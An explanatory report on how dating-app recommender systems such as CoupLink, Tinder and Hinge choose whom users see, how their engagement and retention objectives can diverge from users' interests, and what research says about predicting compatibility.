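# Delegating the choice of a partner, and other life-shaping decisions, to recommender systems with their own objectives

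## What people hand over when an app chooses whom they meet

Large online dating services run on recommender systems, software that selects and orders the options a person sees. Someone who uses one delegates part of the search for a partner, which means letting another party make or narrow a choice on their behalf. People delegated this search to matchmakers and relatives before there were apps. In online dating, the company's engineers tune the software to increase some quantity, such as likes or renewed subscriptions, which is called the system's objective. When the objective departs from the user's interest, the result is misaligned delegation. Job sites raise the same worry, but the conflict of interest is easier to see in dating, because two people who find each other may both stop being customers.

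### From a profile to a deleted app

Take a man of 32 in Tokyo who wants to marry and joins CoupLink, a Japanese dating service that has had more than 1.5 million users. He fills in a profile and states whom he is looking for. Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*, worked with the company's live prediction models and describe what happens next. CoupLink cuts its membership down to a pool of eligible candidates, using conditions such as distance and difference in age. For each woman $j$ in the pool of man $i$, its models then predict four probabilities from registration details and past activity:

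- $\lambda_i$, that he opens the recommendations the next day
- $\alpha_{ij}$, that he likes her if he does
- $\lambda_j$, that she logs in within the next seven days
- $\beta_{ij}$, that she likes him back once she sees his like

The score for the pair is the product of the four:

$$\delta_{ij} = \lambda_i \, \alpha_{ij} \, \lambda_j \, \beta_{ij}$$

Apart from some minor adjustments, CoupLink sorts the women by this score and shows him a fixed number from the top, one at a time, with a new list every day.

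In an invented example, he has a 0.8 chance of opening the app. He would like Aiko with probability 0.3, but she logs in with probability 0.7 and would like him back with probability 0.2, so the pair scores about 0.034. He is half as likely to like Emi (0.15), but she logs in with probability 0.9 and would like him back with probability 0.6, so that pair scores about 0.065. The app shows him Emi first, and if the list is short he may never see Aiko, whom he was more likely to like.

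Considering Aiko's preferences helps him too, because she, unlike a film, has to like him back. Engineers call this reciprocal recommendation, meaning that a recommendation succeeds only if both people accept each other. A system that ignored her side would send him after people who never answer. Sekiya and colleagues simulated both approaches on the same 1,000 men and 1,000 women, drawn from CoupLink's own predictions, and changed only how the women were ranked. When they ranked women only by the man's chance of liking them, each man sent about 4.2 likes a day and got 0.22 mutual likes. When they ranked by the product of both people's chances of liking each other, he sent 3.5 likes and got 0.35 mutual likes.

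The man then likes or skips each woman on the list. If he likes one, the app notifies her, and if she likes him back, the two can exchange messages. (Sekiya and colleagues call this a "date", although the two have not met yet.) The couple decide whether to talk, meet, and keep meeting. In *Exploring the interplay between tinder use, general self-esteem, and sexual self-esteem*, a survey of young European adults, about four in five Tinder users had met a match offline. If all goes well, he ends up in a relationship and makes a successful exit, meaning he deletes the app and leaves the platform because he has found what he came for.

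So the software determines the pool, the scores and the order, and he and the women he meets decide the rest. He can reject as many of the people the app shows him as he likes, but he cannot choose anyone it never shows him.

How much of the choice people hand over depends on the app. CoupLink members can also search by hand, although predicted preferences shape those results too. Users of the American app Hinge cannot search for specific people, according to its help page *Discover Feed*. Facebook Dating users can choose to see profiles in random order, using a "Not sorted" setting described in Meta's *Facebook Dating AI system*. Over time, people have generally handed over more of the choice. *What Happens When Dating Goes Online?* (Ershov, Fong and Yildirim, 2026) recounts how the first dating sites of the 1990s and early 2000s relied on long questionnaires (eHarmony's had 258 questions)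 and often let members search the database by criteria such as age and height. The phone apps that followed showed one profile at a time, which users accepted or dismissed with a swipe.

The man also delegates the choice of which women see him, which is easier to overlook. The app makes this choice using the same scores that determine whom he sees. Sekiya and colleagues point out that CoupLink users can count the likes they get but cannot find out how many people were shown their profile. Someone with no likes cannot tell whether fifty people passed or nobody saw the profile.

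### What the systems are tuned to increase

CoupLink's score is aimed at mutual likes. Other companies publish less, but what they publish suggests that their apps target events at about the same stage. Meta lists three main predictions behind Facebook Dating: how likely the user is to exchange messages with someone, to like their profile, and to spend time looking at it. Tinder prioritizes people who are active at the same time, and adjusts its suggestions according to likes, rejections and the kinds of photos a user has liked before. It has dropped its old "Elo score", a rating borrowed from chess. According to Tinder's *Most Compatible* help page, the app gives that label to a person with whom the user is more likely to have a conversation. Hinge, which introduced a new deep-learning system in 2025, learns from each like and match, and shows two people to each other only if each meets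 the other's "dealbreakers".

Most of these quantities measure engagement, or activity on the platform, such as swipes, messages, sessions and time spent. Engagement is easy to count, and the data arrive within seconds or days. Most of what users want also requires some engagement, since two people who match have to exchange messages before they can go on to marry.

A company can also aim for user retention, a goal further from the match itself. Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, call it the ultimate goal of most platforms and build a ranking method to maximise it. In their test on data from a large Japanese dating platform, they count a user as retained if he or she logs in again the following month, and otherwise as churned, the industry's word for users who leave for any reason. The data therefore record a man who meets his future wife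 and deletes the app in the same way as a man who gave up in disgust.

In simulations with artificial users, the method kept more people on the platform than a ranking that maximised matches did, but produced only about 70% as many matches. This may be less bad for users than it sounds, because the method works largely by steering matches away from people who already have plenty and towards people who would otherwise leave for lack of them. Some users gain a good deal from that. Still, the simulations show that maximising matches and maximising returning users are different targets, and that a company has to pick one or mix them.

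### How the companies earn money, and from how many people

Dating companies earn money from subscriptions, paid extras and advertising. Match.com charges a monthly fee for contacting additional people, while the early sites Plenty of Fish and OkCupid were free and earned their money from advertising, according to Ershov and colleagues. Most of the big apps now give away a basic version and sell upgrades. Hinge lets only paying subscribers set preferences on height, politics and family plans. It also sells "Roses", which mark a like as special. Users get one free each week, and Fortune (2024) put the price of three more at about $10.

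Planet Money's *The dating app paradox* cites a Pew survey in which only about a third of Americans who had used dating apps had ever paid for one, and a Morgan Stanley estimate that payers spend $18 to $19 a month. At Grindr, an app for gay men and other LGBTQ people, subscribers are under 10% of users but bring in more than 80% of revenue, according to Marketplace's *How dating apps hope to win users back* (2026). Grindr has just launched an AI-powered tier at $120 a month, while most apps' add-ons cost between $15 and $50. The pressure to find high-paying customers is growing, since worldwide revenue from dating apps fell in 2025 for the first time.

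Subscriptions bring in money for every month a user stays. Advertising earns money from users' attention, and paid extras sell best to people who are not getting what they want from the free version. None of these brings in money directly when a user finds a partner and leaves. Economists have modelled whether this gives a platform reason to delay its users' success. Success does bring in money indirectly, because happy couples tell their single friends about the app, which Hinge calls vital to its business.

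SSRS (2026), an American polling firm, found in January 2026 that 37% of US adults had ever used a dating site or app and 6% were currently using one. Among people under 30, the figures were 51% and 10%. Half of those who had ever used one had been in a committed relationship with somebody they met there.

Estimates of how many couples meet online vary widely, mostly because they count different couples:

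| Who was counted | Share who met online | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US heterosexual couples, 2017 survey | about 39% (22% in 2009) | Stanford News (2019) |
| All US adults with a partner, Pew survey | about 10%, through a dating site or app | Planet Money |
| US couples who married in 2024 or planned a 2025 wedding | 27% | Global Dating Insights' *Dating Apps Account for Over a Quarter of U.S. Marriages in 2025* |
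| Britons' current or most recent relationship, July 2026 | about 11%, through apps; about 20% for people in their thirties | YouGov (2026) |

The 39% is best read as a figure for couples who had met recently. Pew's 10% covers everyone with a partner, including people who married before dating sites existed. The wedding figure comes from nearly 17,000 couples on a wedding-planning platform, who may not be typical. Together, these figures suggest that between a quarter and two fifths of new American couples now meet online, and that the share among all couples will keep rising as older couples drop out of the count. The share appears to be lower in Britain, where work and mutual friends are still the most common ways to meet.

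### Why choosing a partner differs from choosing a film

People let software narrow their choices every evening when they look for something to watch. A bad suggestion wastes at most two hours. They know by the end that it was bad, and they pick something else the next night. After fifty evenings they have a fair idea of whether the suggestions are any good, and they can easily ignore them if they aren't.

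Choosing a partner has none of these safeguards. People do it rarely. The median Briton in the YouGov survey had had three relationships in a lifetime, and almost half of current relationships in Britain have lasted more than 20 years. The result of the choice may take years to show. By then it is hard to reverse, because the couple may share a home and children, and even if they don't, they can't get those years back. There is also little chance to learn from repetition, since a person who has chosen three times, in different circumstances each time, cannot say much about the quality of the advice. Nor can anyone compare their marriage with the one they would have had with someone the app left off its list. In this report, a "life-shaping" decision is one with these features.

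The software is in much the same position. It records within seconds whether the man liked Emi, but it will probably never receive data on whether they were happy together six years later, because both will have deleted the app. It has less feedback on outcomes than a film service, which can at least record whether people finish a film.

An app shapes a user's life through whom it includes in the pool and leaves out over months of looking, rather than through any single swipe. Many users are also making a smaller choice, closer to choosing a film. Finding an exclusive partner was the main reason for 58% of the people who had used dating apps, but the full results of the same poll, SSRS's *The Public and Online Dating 2026* (2026), show that 20% mainly wanted something fun or interesting to do and 8% mainly wanted casual sex. An app whose objectives differed from theirs would harm these users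 less, and they would notice the problem sooner.

### The argument for harm

The case that dating apps harm people who delegate to them rests on four premises.

1. Users rely on the system's selection.
2. The system's objective departs from their interest.
3. The selection changes how their lives go.
4. Users cannot detect or correct the difference.

If all four hold, the conclusion is that users are harmed by delegating. Each premise can fail separately, and for different reasons.

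People rely on these apps to different degrees. Someone who uses three apps and also meets people through friends has handed over much less than someone who has moved to a new city and knows no one there.

The companies reject the second premise outright. Match Group, which owns Tinder, Hinge and dozens of other dating services, told Planet Money that successful outcomes drive its business and that "keeping users engaged on the apps" does not. An app's objective can also differ from a user's interest but produce nearly the same list of people, in which case the difference is harmless.

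The third premise is not obvious. Suppose nobody can predict which of the few hundred people in the man's pool would make him happy, and he could be about equally happy with many of them. Then a ranking tuned for the wrong thing would change whom he marries without making his life worse, though it might make his search longer.

The fourth premise has to explain why users don't leave. They have done so in the past. Planet Money describes daters moving from Tinder to Bumble and then to Hinge as they came to see each app as worse. Switching corrects the problem only if people can tell that the app's choice of matches is at fault, rather than their photos or luck, and only if the next app has a different objective.

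Whether the app harms the man in Tokyo also depends on the alternative. He might be worse off than if it showed him the same people in a better order, but still better off than with no app. Evidence that a better order would help him would justify changing how the app ranks people, but telling him to delete it would require evidence that he isn't better off with it.

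## What a user's interest is, and the measures that stand in for it

The man in Tokyo told CoupLink that he wants to marry, but his interest is less clear if he spends two hours an evening swiping and answers almost nobody who writes to him. We can't say that an app's objective departs from his interest until we say what his interest is. There are four serious candidates: what he says he wants, what he chooses, how he later feels about the result, and what he would endorse on reflection, given the relevant facts and time to think. Economists call the wishes people report their stated preferences, and the wishes inferred from their choices their revealed preferences. Recommender systems mostly use revealed preferences, because choices are what the software records.

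### Four standards, tried on awkward users

Suppose the man enjoys swiping for its own sake. Judging by his choices, he wants more profiles. But he says he wants a wife, which calls for fewer profiles and more women who would write back. Looking back, he will probably see the swiping as harmless if he marries at 34, but he may resent every hour of it if he is still swiping at 40. On reflection, he might keep some of the swiping because he enjoys it, and stop where it takes time away from dates. That is probably the most sensible answer, but the app has no data on it. His stated goal shouldn't automatically take priority either, because people also write "looking for marriage" to satisfy a parent or because the form has no option for "not sure".

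A woman who wants casual dates is an easier case. If she knows what she wants, her interest is the same by all four standards, and an app tuned to produce marriages would serve her badly. More than a quarter of the app users in the SSRS poll mainly wanted casual sex or some fun, so even the seemingly best measure, a count of relationships, would not show how well the app served them. The company has to find out what each person came for.

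Users' aims also change. Someone may join at 24 for fun, want children by 29, and never update her profile, though her choices may show the change. Match Group's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) to investors describes a feature Hinge is testing, Your Type Lately, which lets users say in their own words what they are currently looking for and adjusts their recommendations to fit. That would deal with changes the app didn't cause, but an app can also change what a user wants. After a year of conversations that lead to nothing, a person may conclude that she only ever wanted some fun. Her words, her choices and perhaps even her later contentment would then all agree, though all would partly result from poor service. The reflective standard can still catch this, because it lets us ask whether she would accept the way her aim changed.

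The hardest case is a man who says he wants a partner and uses three dating apps, but would be happier single. His words and his choices both give a false picture of his interest, and his later feelings would reveal the mistake only if he tried living without the apps for a while. If a company's engineers predicted all this correctly and made the app show him nobody, they would be acting in his interest. He would still be right to be furious, because whether to look for a partner is his decision, even when he gets it wrong. The company could decently make it easy for him to leave and not pester him to come back.

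The reflective standard is therefore the best definition of a user's interest, but a dangerous instruction to give a company. Nobody can observe what a person would endorse under ideal conditions, and a company that claims to know can justify almost anything. A more workable approach is for the company to use the other three standards as evidence of what the user would endorse. It can ask people what they want, more than once and at a calm moment, look at what they choose, and ask them afterwards how it went. When the evidence conflicts, the user should decide.

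### The other person's interest

Whatever standard applies to the man also applies to the women the app shows him. They have delegated their search too, so the company works for both sides, like an estate agent who acts for both the buyer and the seller. Often this causes no trouble, because a match that one of them doesn't want is usually a waste of time for the other. But if a man who wants casual sex claims to want marriage, showing him to women who want to marry serves his interests and works against theirs. A popular woman may also be the best available suggestion for 500 men but not want to meet 490 of them.

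Requiring a mutual like gives a woman on a dating app some protection, but when she gives her consent she has only a few photos and whatever the man chose to write. A company that scores its service one user at a time will miss the harms that result. It will count a long conversation as a success for both people, even if she spent it finding out that he had lied.

### Why more use can leave people worse off

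Many people regret the time they spend on online platforms. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) sets aside the usual explanation, that companies put profit first, and assumes a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl out of kindness, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away.

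Their model concerns feeds of posts and videos. A user looks at one item after another, and two decision-makers inside the user share control. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts to the item on the screen, while "system 2" looks ahead. Kleinberg and his co-authors count system 2's preferences as what the person actually wants, which puts them close to the reflective standard. Four quantities drive the model:

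- $\bar{v}$, the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested
- $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time
- $q$, the probability after each item that system 2 still wants to go on
- $p$, the probability that an item hooks system 1, so that the user goes on to the next one without thinking (the economists' word for this is "moreishness")

A session has two phases. While system 2 is interested, the user gains $\bar{v} - W$ per item on average, and this phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average. Then system 2 has had enough, but the user cannot leave until an item fails to hook system 1. This adds another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each one costs the user $W$ and gives nothing back. The expected net value of a session, $S$, and its expected length, $T$, are therefore

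$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar{v} - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the expected value would be negative, system 2 never opens the app, and both quantities are zero.

The term with $p$ lengthens the session and lowers its value. The term with $q$ lengthens the session and raises its value, as long as items are worth more than the alternative. The platform observes only the length. With invented numbers, $\bar{v} = 1.5$ and $W = 1$, the formulas give:

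| Content | $p$ | $q$ | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 1/2 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 4/5 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| At the limit | 5/6 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 |
| Past the limit | 6/7 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer, not moreish | 0 | 14/15 | 15 | 7.5 |

So a user whose sessions are 15 items long can be getting a value of 7.5 from the app, or nothing. If an engineer keeps making the content more moreish, engagement rises until the user abruptly quits, which Kleinberg and his co-authors call going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the highest engagement leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero.

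Moreish content isn't always bad, since people may also value the items that hook them. Suppose that in the same example $\bar{v}$ rises with moreishness, as $1.5 + 0.4p$. The user then does best at $p = 0.5$, with 11 items and a net value of 6, which is better than with no moreishness. Engagement, however, peaks at about $p = 0.9$, with nearly 19 items and a net value of zero. Engagement is a good guide to how the user is doing up to a point, but data on session length do not show where that point is. A well-meaning outsider would face the same difficulty. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a browser plugin that re-ranked content on the user's behalf would also have to go by what the user does, unless it had other information.

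The model is theoretical, and people on a dating app are not interchangeable items. But the ways it fails to fit dating mostly make engagement a worse guide to a user's interest. In the model, users can estimate what an average visit is worth to them, and they stop visiting when that value is negative. Someone who feels grubby after an hour of videos has a fair basis for that estimate. The value of an hour on a dating app, however, lies mostly in whom it leads to, perhaps months later, so a user may continue long after the visits have stopped being worthwhile, or give up too early.

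A system's objective can depart from the user's interest even if the company behind it means well. Match Group may be sincere when it insists that it doesn't profit from keeping people engaged, but its apps could still serve people badly if its engineers learn what users want only from how those users behave.

### Recommenders that go by what people say they want

The obvious alternative is to ask users what they want. Several recent studies have tried this with social media feeds, where researchers can build a rival ranking and compare it with the platform's own. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared feeds that followed young adults' stated preferences with a feed that maximised engagement. The stated-preference feeds agreed with the engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, so shuffling the posts would have matched what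 these people said they wanted better than ranking them for engagement.

The gap was widest at the top of the feed and shrank lower down because both rankings drew on the same limited pool of posts. A similar gap would matter more on an app like CoupLink, where users see only the top of the list. But the gap may not be as large in dating, since a like commits a person to more than a click on a headline does and may be closer to what they want.

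People may also ask for a feed that suits the reader they would like to be, then find it dull. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested this by interviewing participants about what they wanted, building feeds from the interviews and asking the participants to compare them with a baseline feed. They preferred the interview feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29%, and had no preference 23% of the time. In another group, who stated their wishes through a structured manual procedure, 33% preferred the new feed, 28% the baseline and 37% neither, a result that did not differ significantly from no preference.

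Asking people helped only when the researchers drew them out. Most dating apps ask with menus and sliders, which look more like the procedure that made no clear difference. Even after an interview, nearly three in ten people preferred the baseline.

Asking people about their values gets closer to what they would endorse on reflection. In an experiment with 141 participants, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) re-ranked posts from each person's Twitter feed by one of that person's four most important values. Participants compared the top twenty posts with the top twenty from Twitter's engagement ranking and said which set contained more content reflecting that value. This tests whether the software can turn a value into a ranking that the person who holds it recognises. The researchers used posts the engagement algorithm had already selected, partly because a company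 could add this re-ranking step without replacing its existing system. A dating company could re-rank its pool of candidates in the same way.

All of these comparisons rest on what people think of a feed when they see it. That may be enough for judging a feed, but it is weaker evidence about partners. Whether the qualities people say they want in a partner predict whom they will like is a separate question. Dating companies are moving a little in this direction anyway. Besides Hinge's Your Type Lately, Tinder is testing a text search in Canada, and Match Group reports that about 10% of users with the feature submitted a search.

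### From swipes to messages

However a company defines its users' interest, its engineers need a number they can get soon enough to use. They use a proxy measure, which is easy to count and stands in for the outcome that matters. In dating, the proxies roughly follow the stages of a relationship, from the first look to a life together.

Swipes are the furthest from the outcome. A user can make dozens within minutes, and each records one person's reaction to a few photos and some lines of text. A match is better evidence because it takes two such judgments, but a company can raise the number of matches by showing people who like nearly everybody to each other. Companies still present matches as results. Match Group (2025) reported in August that Hinge's new AI recommendation algorithm had increased matches and exchanges of contact details by 15% since March.

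Messages take effort, and counting them excludes the matches that people collect but never write to. Even a single "hey" counts as a message, so a company that wants to know whether a match is progressing has to decide how much conversation is enough, which Tinder set at six exchanges.

### Tinder's "sparks"

Spencer Rascoff became chief executive of Match Group in February 2025 and took over Tinder as well that July. Umoh (2026), in *Tinder's CEO is betting that better conversations can rescue a stagnant business*, reports that one of his first moves was to ask Tinder's employees what success looked like, and that he recalls blank stares. Those who did answer, including designers and software engineers, often cited the quarterly profit targets the company had promised Wall Street, which designers and engineers could hardly use to decide what to build. Tinder's stated mission was to help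 people form connections, but its staff had no shared way to tell whether they were doing so.

Rascoff's measure is the "spark", a conversation in which two matched users go back and forth six times or more. After studying millions of messages, the company concluded that chats this long more often led to flirting and plans to meet. Match Group's *Q1 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) define a companion figure, Sparks Coverage, as the percentage of users who have a spark in a given period.

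A year or so later, matches were up 14% and, according to Rascoff, more users were reaching the threshold. But in the second quarter of 2026, Umoh reports, Tinder's revenue fell 1% to about $457 million, its paying users fell 5% to 8.5 million, and its daily users fell 4%.

The company's own figures don't support the idea that Tinder lost business because it started helping people. Its paying users had already fallen 7% in 2024, before Rascoff arrived. Match Group also estimates that tests and product changes meant to improve the experience cost Tinder about $8 million in the quarter. Without that loss, revenue would have risen by somewhat less than 1% instead of falling 1%, so the company gave up only a little income to improve the product. In the latest results, which cover the whole group rather than Tinder alone, revenue fell 2.5% and paying users fell 5% (StockStory, *Match Group’s (NASDAQ:MTCH)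 Q3 2026 earnings results*, 2026).

In the second quarter, 4% fewer Tinder users had a spark than a year earlier. The share of users who had one rose by 2%, but Tinder had 7% fewer monthly users. A share can rise because the app has improved or because the least talkative people have left. The company's account of July suggests the app improved. It says both figures had moved "substantially higher" by the end of the month, after Tinder updated its recommendation algorithm in the middle of it, and the mix of users can't have changed much in two weeks.

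Sparks are surely a better target for engineers than quarterly profit, but it is harder to say whether they measure the user's interest or the company's. Match Group has described them both ways, and both descriptions are fair. On an earnings call, it called them "a strong proxy for real connection". Its results for late 2025 carried the heading *Tinder Sparks Coverage, a Core Engagement Metric for Conversations, Increased 4% Y/Y*.

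The company's theory is that more sparks improve retention and word of mouth, which bring in more users. It defines retention as the share of existing users who are still active after 30 days. The theory holds well enough for most people, since someone whose good conversation came to nothing has a reason to come back and try again. But when a spark quickly leads to a relationship, two people stop using the app and retention falls. If Tinder's engineers judged sparks by retention, they would come to prefer pleasant conversations that don't lead to relationships.

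### Phone numbers, dates and "good churn" at Hinge

Hinge has worried about this for longer. Mixpanel, an analytics company, interviewed Devin Markell, then Hinge's data lead, for a blog article titled *Hinge's “good churn” connects 50,000 dates a week*. The article is undated and several years old, and its author is plainly a fan, so it is better evidence of how Hinge's staff thought than of how well the app worked. Markell distinguishes users who leave because they have met someone from users who leave for other reasons, and counts the first kind of departure, the "good churn" of the title, as a win.

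The event data look the same in both cases, so Hinge combined them with surveys. In the article's hypothetical example, 20% of users leave in a month, which would alarm most companies. But a survey shows that 70% of those who left had started dating someone they met through the app. Out of 1,000 users, 140 left because Hinge worked and 60 left for other reasons. If those two numbers were swapped, churn would still be 20%, but the company would have a serious problem.

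Markell's team cared about people swapping phone numbers, which Hinge could count inside the app. A swap is closer to the outcome than a long chat is, because two people who swap numbers usually intend to continue outside the app. The count misses couples who agree on a bar and a time without swapping numbers, and it includes people who give out a number because that is easier than saying no.

Hinge also studied 1,000 couples who had got together within two months of joining. On average they exchanged about 25 messages over three days before swapping phone numbers, which is more than enough to count as a spark by Tinder's measure. This mildly supports Tinder's threshold, but the study covered only successful couples, so it cannot show how many unsuccessful pairs also sent 25 messages.

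Once two users have exchanged phone numbers, the app can no longer see what happens between them, so the company has to ask. Hinge has used a short in-app survey called "We Met" to ask matched users whether they went on a date and whether they would want to see the other person again. Only some users reply, and people who have just fallen in love may have stopped opening the app. Still, unlike the earlier measures, the survey covers what happened off the app and how users felt about it afterwards. It can also record that one person enjoyed the date and the other didn't.

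Match Group now describes Hinge's team as building towards a single objective, "helping users get out on great dates". That is much closer to what most users want than a spark is, but someone could have a great first date every month for three years, and so do very well by this measure, without finding a partner. The company's remarks to investors for the first two quarters of 2026 give Hinge's revenue and paying users but no count of dates, so outsiders can't tell how well Hinge is meeting its objective.

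A relationship is the last step a company could plausibly count, and few of the earlier steps lead to one. Mixpanel credits Hinge with 50,000 dates a week, of which 3,000 (6%) turned into relationships. Even that count records only that a relationship began. Markell noticed that some of Hinge's most effective users were newly single people who had come back after a long absence and knew by then that they had to write first.

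### Goodhart's law

Tinder's engineers set the threshold for a spark at six exchanges because conversations of that length had tended to lead to plans to meet. But nobody at Tinder was trying to produce those conversations at the time. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. An engineer whose bonus depends on sparks can raise them by finding better matches, but also by adding prompts that keep a flagging chat alive or by favouring users who enjoy texting and never meet anyone. The engineer can do any of this in good faith, because each method raises sparks and the engineer has been told that sparks are good.

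An invented example shows how this can lead to the wrong choice. A team tests two rankings, X and Y, on 1,000 introductions each.

| | Long conversations | Share that become relationships | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking X | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Ranking Y | 70 | 10% | 7 |

If the company rewards the team for conversations, the team picks X and can report 43% more of them than with Y, but users would have got 40% more relationships from Y. The proxy has some value, because long conversations do lead to relationships under both rankings. It fails here because the rankings differ in how often conversations become relationships, and the team never measures that rate. Y produces more relationships than X as long as more than about 7% of its conversations become relationships.

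The team would have a practical excuse. Assuming independent introductions and the usual statistical standards, it would need about 1,400 introductions per ranking to detect the difference in conversations and about 23,000 to detect the difference in relationships. For an app with millions of users, 23,000 is not many. It would be harder to ask those people some months later whether they were still together, and to delay the decision until they had answered.

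## Whether compatibility can be predicted before two people meet

Even if a dating company waited to learn which of its introductions became happy relationships, it could use that knowledge to match new users only if information recorded before two people meet shows how well they will suit each other. According to *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, 2017), sites such as Chemistry.com and OkCupid claimed to find people who would "click" at a first meeting, and eHarmony claimed to predict long-term compatibility. If software can make these predictions, an app that ranks people by anything else is keeping its users from better partners. The premise that the app's selection changes how users' lives go is much weaker if such predictions are impossible.

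### Choosiness, popularity and the pair

Much of one person's desire for another has nothing to do with the two of them as a pair. Some people like nearly everyone they meet, and nearly everyone likes some people. Psychologists therefore split the desire of person $i$ for person $j$ into a sum:

$$D_{ij} = \mu + a_i + p_j + r_{ij}$$

- $\mu$ is the average desire across all pairs
- $a_i$ is how much more than average $i$ tends to like people (the actor effect, which is low for choosy people)
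- $p_j$ is how much more than average people tend to like $j$ (the partner effect, or popularity)
- $r_{ij}$ is whatever is particular to this pair (the relationship effect)

Only the last term, $r$, is compatibility. Actor variance is how much $a$ differs between people, partner variance is how much $p$ differs between people, and relationship variance is how much $r$ differs between pairs.

In an invented example, three men meet the same three women and rate their desire for each woman from 1 to 9. The part of each rating specific to that pair, $r_{ij}$, is in brackets.

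| | Mika | Nao | Yui | His average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ken | 7 (−1) | 8 (+2) | 3 (−1) | 6 |
| Sho | 8 (+1) | 4 (−1) | 3 (0) | 5 |
| Ryo | 6 (0) | 3 (−1) | 3 (+1) | 4 |
| Her average | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The overall average is 5. Ken's average is 6, so his actor effect is +1, and Nao's average is 5, so her partner effect is 0. That gives an expected rating of 5 + 1 + 0 = 6. Ken gave her 8, so the pair's own part is +2. For Mika, the expected rating is 5 + 1 + 2 = 8. Ken gave her 7, so that pair's own part is −1.

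Software that knew only how choosy and how popular people are would rank Mika first for all three men, which is right for Sho and Ryo but wrong for Ken. If each man must be paired with a different woman, knowing who is popular doesn't help raise the total of the men's ratings, because every man's $a$ and every woman's $p$ counts toward it however they pair up. The total is always 15 plus the three pair effects, $r$, so these account for the whole difference between the best arrangement (Ken with Nao, Sho with Mika, Ryo with Yui), which gives 19, and the worst, which gives 13.

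A matchmaker who can predict popularity can still help, for example by leaving out people whom nobody likes or who like nobody. But among people who will all find someone, a matchmaker can make the group better off only by knowing something about specific pairs.

### Four-minute dates

Joel, Eastwick and Finkel tried to predict all three effects in two groups of undergraduates, 163 who went speed-dating in 2005 and 187 who went in 2007. Each student spent half an hour on an online questionnaire about their personality, values, well-being, how attractive they thought they were and what they wanted in a partner. It covered 182 characteristics in 2005 and 112 in 2007. A week or two later, each student had four-minute dates with about twelve people of the other sex. After every date, they rated how much they liked the person, how sexually attracted they were and how likely they were to agree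 to see the person again.

Compatibility between the two particular people accounted for 31–36% of the variation in desire, so there was plenty of it to predict. Popularity accounted for 23–26%, choosiness for 12–14%, and measurement error for the rest.

The researchers used random forests, a machine-learning method that builds thousands of decision trees, each from a random sample of the people and the questions, and averages their predictions. The method can handle more questions than there are people. It can also find combinations that nobody thought to look for, such as extraverts appealing especially to people with low self-esteem. It scores each tree's predictions on observations not used to build that tree.

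| What the models predicted | Variation explained by the questionnaires | Correlation with actual desire when trained on 2005 and tested on 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| How much a person desires others in general | 5–18% | .19 |
| How much others desire a person in general | 18–27% | .26 |
| A man's desire for a particular woman | −4.6% to −0.2% | −.06 |
| A woman's desire for a particular man | −2.7% to 1.3% | .02 |

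Students whose questionnaires showed that they thought they were attractive were in fact more popular, and students had some idea of how choosy they would be. But the questionnaires were useless for predicting which pairs of students would be compatible.

A negative percentage looks like a mistake, but it has a simple meaning. The formula for the share of variance explained is

$$1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the model}}{\text{variance of what it predicts}}$$

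A model that ignores the questionnaires and predicts the average for every pair scores zero. The part of attraction specific to a pair has an average of zero, so for that part the model predicts no special attraction between anyone. A model with larger errors scores below zero, usually because it fits coincidences among the pairs it was trained on. The worst model of men's desire had a mean squared error of 1.90, while predicting the average would have given about 1.82, so ignoring the questionnaires would have been slightly more accurate.

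The method, random forests, seems to have been sound. Given the students' impressions straight after each date, it explained 16–29% of the part of desire that was particular to the pair, and the best predictor was a feeling of chemistry. This hardly counts as prediction, because someone who reports chemistry has almost reported desire already, but it shows that random forests can detect what is particular to a pair when the data contain it. They also found the right combinations in artificial data that the researchers had built from matching traits and preferences.

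A more serious limitation is that the students were nearly all about 20, so nobody had to choose between a 20-year-old and a 40-year-old. People in a more varied group might have paired off predictably by age, religion or social background, and apps already let users filter on some of these. The questionnaires also recorded only what people said about themselves, and each pair met for only four minutes. Traits may matter more once two people know each other better.

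The studies were also small for their purpose, at about 1,000 pairs each. Joel and her colleagues suggest that compatibility might consist of a great many tiny effects. Finding them could take many thousands of participants, as finding such effects did in genetics.

### Couples who are already together

eHarmony's customers wanted a marriage, and a formula could fail to predict attraction after four minutes but still predict who would be happy after ten years. The largest body of evidence on happiness in relationships comes from Joel, Eastwick and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality*. They pooled 43 datasets from 29 laboratories, covering 11,196 couples followed for an average of 14 months, and ran random forests on each one.

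People's judgements of their own relationship explained about 45% of the variation in their current satisfaction with it, and up to 18% at the end of the study. The most reliable predictors were believing one's partner is committed, appreciating the partner and being satisfied with one's sex life. Characteristics of the two individuals, such as depression, life satisfaction and discomfort with closeness, explained 21% of the variation in current satisfaction and up to 12% at the end. No set of measures explained more than 5% of the variation in how satisfaction changed over time.

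A matchmaker can't use the 45%, because the best predictors of how a relationship will go are features of the relationship, such as love and closeness, which don't exist until two people have met. One typical item was "I feel very lucky to have my partner in my life", and nobody can answer that about a stranger. Finkel, Eastwick and three other psychologists had criticised the matching sites on these grounds in a 2012 review, *Online dating: A critical analysis from the perspective of psychological science*.

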